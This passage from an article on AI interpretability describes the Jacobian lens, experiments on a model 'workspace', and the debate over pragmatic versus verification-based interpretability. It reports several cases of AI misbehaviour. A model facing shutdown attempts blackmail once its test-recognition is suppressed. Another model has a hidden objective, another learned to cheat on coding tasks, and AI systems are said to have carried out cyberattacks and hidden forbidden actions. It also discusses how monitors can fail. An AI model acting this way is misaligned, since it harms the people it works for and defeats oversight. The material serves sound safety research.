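Their main tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t also changes the final layer's stream at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of this effect for very small changes. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts and many pairs of positions:

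J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ at or after t

To interpret an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual final step. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the reading at the middle layers is "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing on that prompt. But averaging can hide effects. The slope of |x| is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, so for inputs spread evenly around zero the average slope is 0. A J-lens on the input of either absolute-value network would show no effect from x, although x completely determines the output. One layer later, in the two-neuron network, the output has a slope of 1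 with respect to each neuron, so the lens would work. Something similar might explain why the readings are mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction in each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with non-negative weights. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of its variance.

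### Testing the workspace claim

Most of the tests swap one concept for another and check whether the output changes accordingly. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the example above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" vector might simply contain some of the answer "8". To test this, the team swapped the intermediate concept and, separately, the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes the number.

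They also derived each concept's representation without the lens, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Experiment | What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | J-space part | 59% |
| Naming an item the model has thought of | Remainder | 5% |
| Two-step questions | J-space part | 61% |
| Two-step questions | Remainder | 28% |
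| Two-step questions | Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

In the naming task, success means the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the two-step questions, it means the predicted answer ranked first.

This contrast is striking because the remainder accounts for most of the variance. But it is partly a result of the method, since the J-lens selects directions that affect the output and the experiments measure changes in the output.

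A test of selectivity is harder to explain this way. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the J-lens vector for the language's name while the model processed questions about them. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages, so the intervention changed some uses of the information without affecting others.

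In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

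The team also tested whether one concept could serve many operations by swapping, for example, France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Only 76 of 192 swaps put the right answer first, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers differently or process them outside the J-space.

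### How far the evidence reaches

This is strong evidence by the usual standards of interpretability. It combines interventions, controls and measurements of the weights, and the team repeated key results on several production models. It still belongs to the second of the four grades of support, agreement on sampled inputs. It supports the claim that some representations can be reported and also used in silent reasoning, but not that all reasoning of a certain kind passes through them.

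The last row of the table shows the gap between these claims. The claim that the answer can change only through these J-space coordinates is a precise claim about paths, and holding the coordinates fixed tests it directly. The answer still changed in 6% of 90 trials, so the claim is false as stated. The true workspace may be larger than the J-space, which would explain the exceptions, but in that case nobody has yet specified the workspace to be verified.

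Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several such gaps. The lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading is also an unstructured list, so it might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.

Part of the noise came from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026 that some positions in the text produce very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average because the original lens weights all positions equally. Their version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readings. It also traces effects backwards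 using a different method, taken from another variant called the R-lens, and then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

This correction strengthens the case that the lens detects something real, since less noise led to better readings. But it also means a concept's absence from the original readings was weaker evidence than it seemed. The J++ lens is still a single linear map for each layer, so effects that change sign between contexts can cancel out.

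### What the lens found in safety tests

The researchers also used the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for about 30 words related to testing and fiction. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

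This shows that the model can attempt blackmail under this intervention. It also suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although it still declined in 93% of the altered runs. These runs don't measure how often it would attempt blackmail in a real situation, because removing the vectors may have other effects too.

The lens also revealed signs of the hidden objective in the chocolate model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from a list that also included "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

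Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its readings on ordinary coding requests included "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were already prominent after the model trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They could therefore reflect those documents rather than an intent to cheat. The same problem affects many audits of planted behaviours.

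Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for selecting transcripts that people should review, and it takes little enough compute to use on a large scale. They do not call it sufficient for monitoring. A model can track the length of a line and break it at the right place without any number appearing in the J-lens, and an undesirable behavior that training has made automatic might also fail to appear there.

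### Why laboratories changed course

By the time of the workspace study, one major laboratory had already given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, wrote that progress towards complete understanding had disappointed them, both in their own work and in that of others. They gave several reasons:

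- Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would disappear.
- Networks compensate for damage, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do, so interventions give unclear results.
- Modern systems use tools and reason over many steps, which makes their algorithms far more complicated than one pass through a network.
- Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with leading models.

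Nanda and colleagues now start with a practical problem and try the simplest method first. Their main example is from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on existing tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers there subtracted a steering vector, a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough to repair a safety test, but warn that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention reveals a hidden tendency or merely has side effects.

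The team judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for the real goal, such as finding a hidden objective that other researchers have planted. It predicted, for example, that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data. This turned out to be mostly false, and the team reduced its work on autoencoders. The team admits that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

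Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that people can now rely less on a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during these incidents, and its activations may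 contain evidence missing from its written output.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

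A monitor can be useful without being sound. If it catches half of the harmful actions that other safeguards miss, it halves the number that get through.

### Should verification be the aim?

Supporters of formal methods think interpretability should aim for guarantees over bounded domains. An engineer would find the mechanism behind a failure, change it, and prove that the change removes the failure without affecting anything else in the domain. They compare this with ordinary software, where programmers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. This approach doesn't require a unique explanation of the network, because a complete search will find any other route to the forbidden output within the domain.

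This standard is attractive because it states exactly what would count as success. The obstacles are the size of the networks and the choice of specification. Somani needed a rebuilt model and a list of 1,280 prompts to certify a circuit, and the Alignment Research Center considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. A proof that a circuit never activates a "deception" feature would be of little use if the feature only partly captured deception.

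Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, doubts that interpretability will ever provide robust guarantees. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that he could see no realistic way of understanding enough of a model's complexities. Henry (2026) reports in *Whatever the Odds* that Nanda is still optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". A developer can act on a single well-supported example of deception, for instance by delaying a release.

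The pragmatic case is weaker when a decision, such as whether to give a model control of critical infrastructure, depends on the absence of a mechanism. Its supporters would combine interpretability with other safeguards, which may greatly reduce the risk. But several imperfect safeguards can all miss the same problem, and partial evidence from each doesn't rule this out.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach also threatens the science. In a comment on the DeepMind post, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that because interpretability takes many resources and has to compete with less demanding methods that ignore a model's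 internals, the projects that survive are those that win on a metric, whether or not they produce understanding. It also points out that natural language autoencoders can describe thoughts that the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends full reverse-engineering as a long-term bet. He wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and expects deep understanding to carry over to new models better than a collection of useful tricks. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on full reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues don't want them all to stop, but would judge the work by its results on practical tasks instead of by how closely it approximates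 a network.

A solver might one day prove that a given direction in a large model stays inactive on every prompt in some domain. To conclude that the model isn't planning to deceive anyone on those prompts, we would also need to know that planning to deceive always activates that direction. This depends on how the rest of the network works, so verification is another reason to keep studying it.
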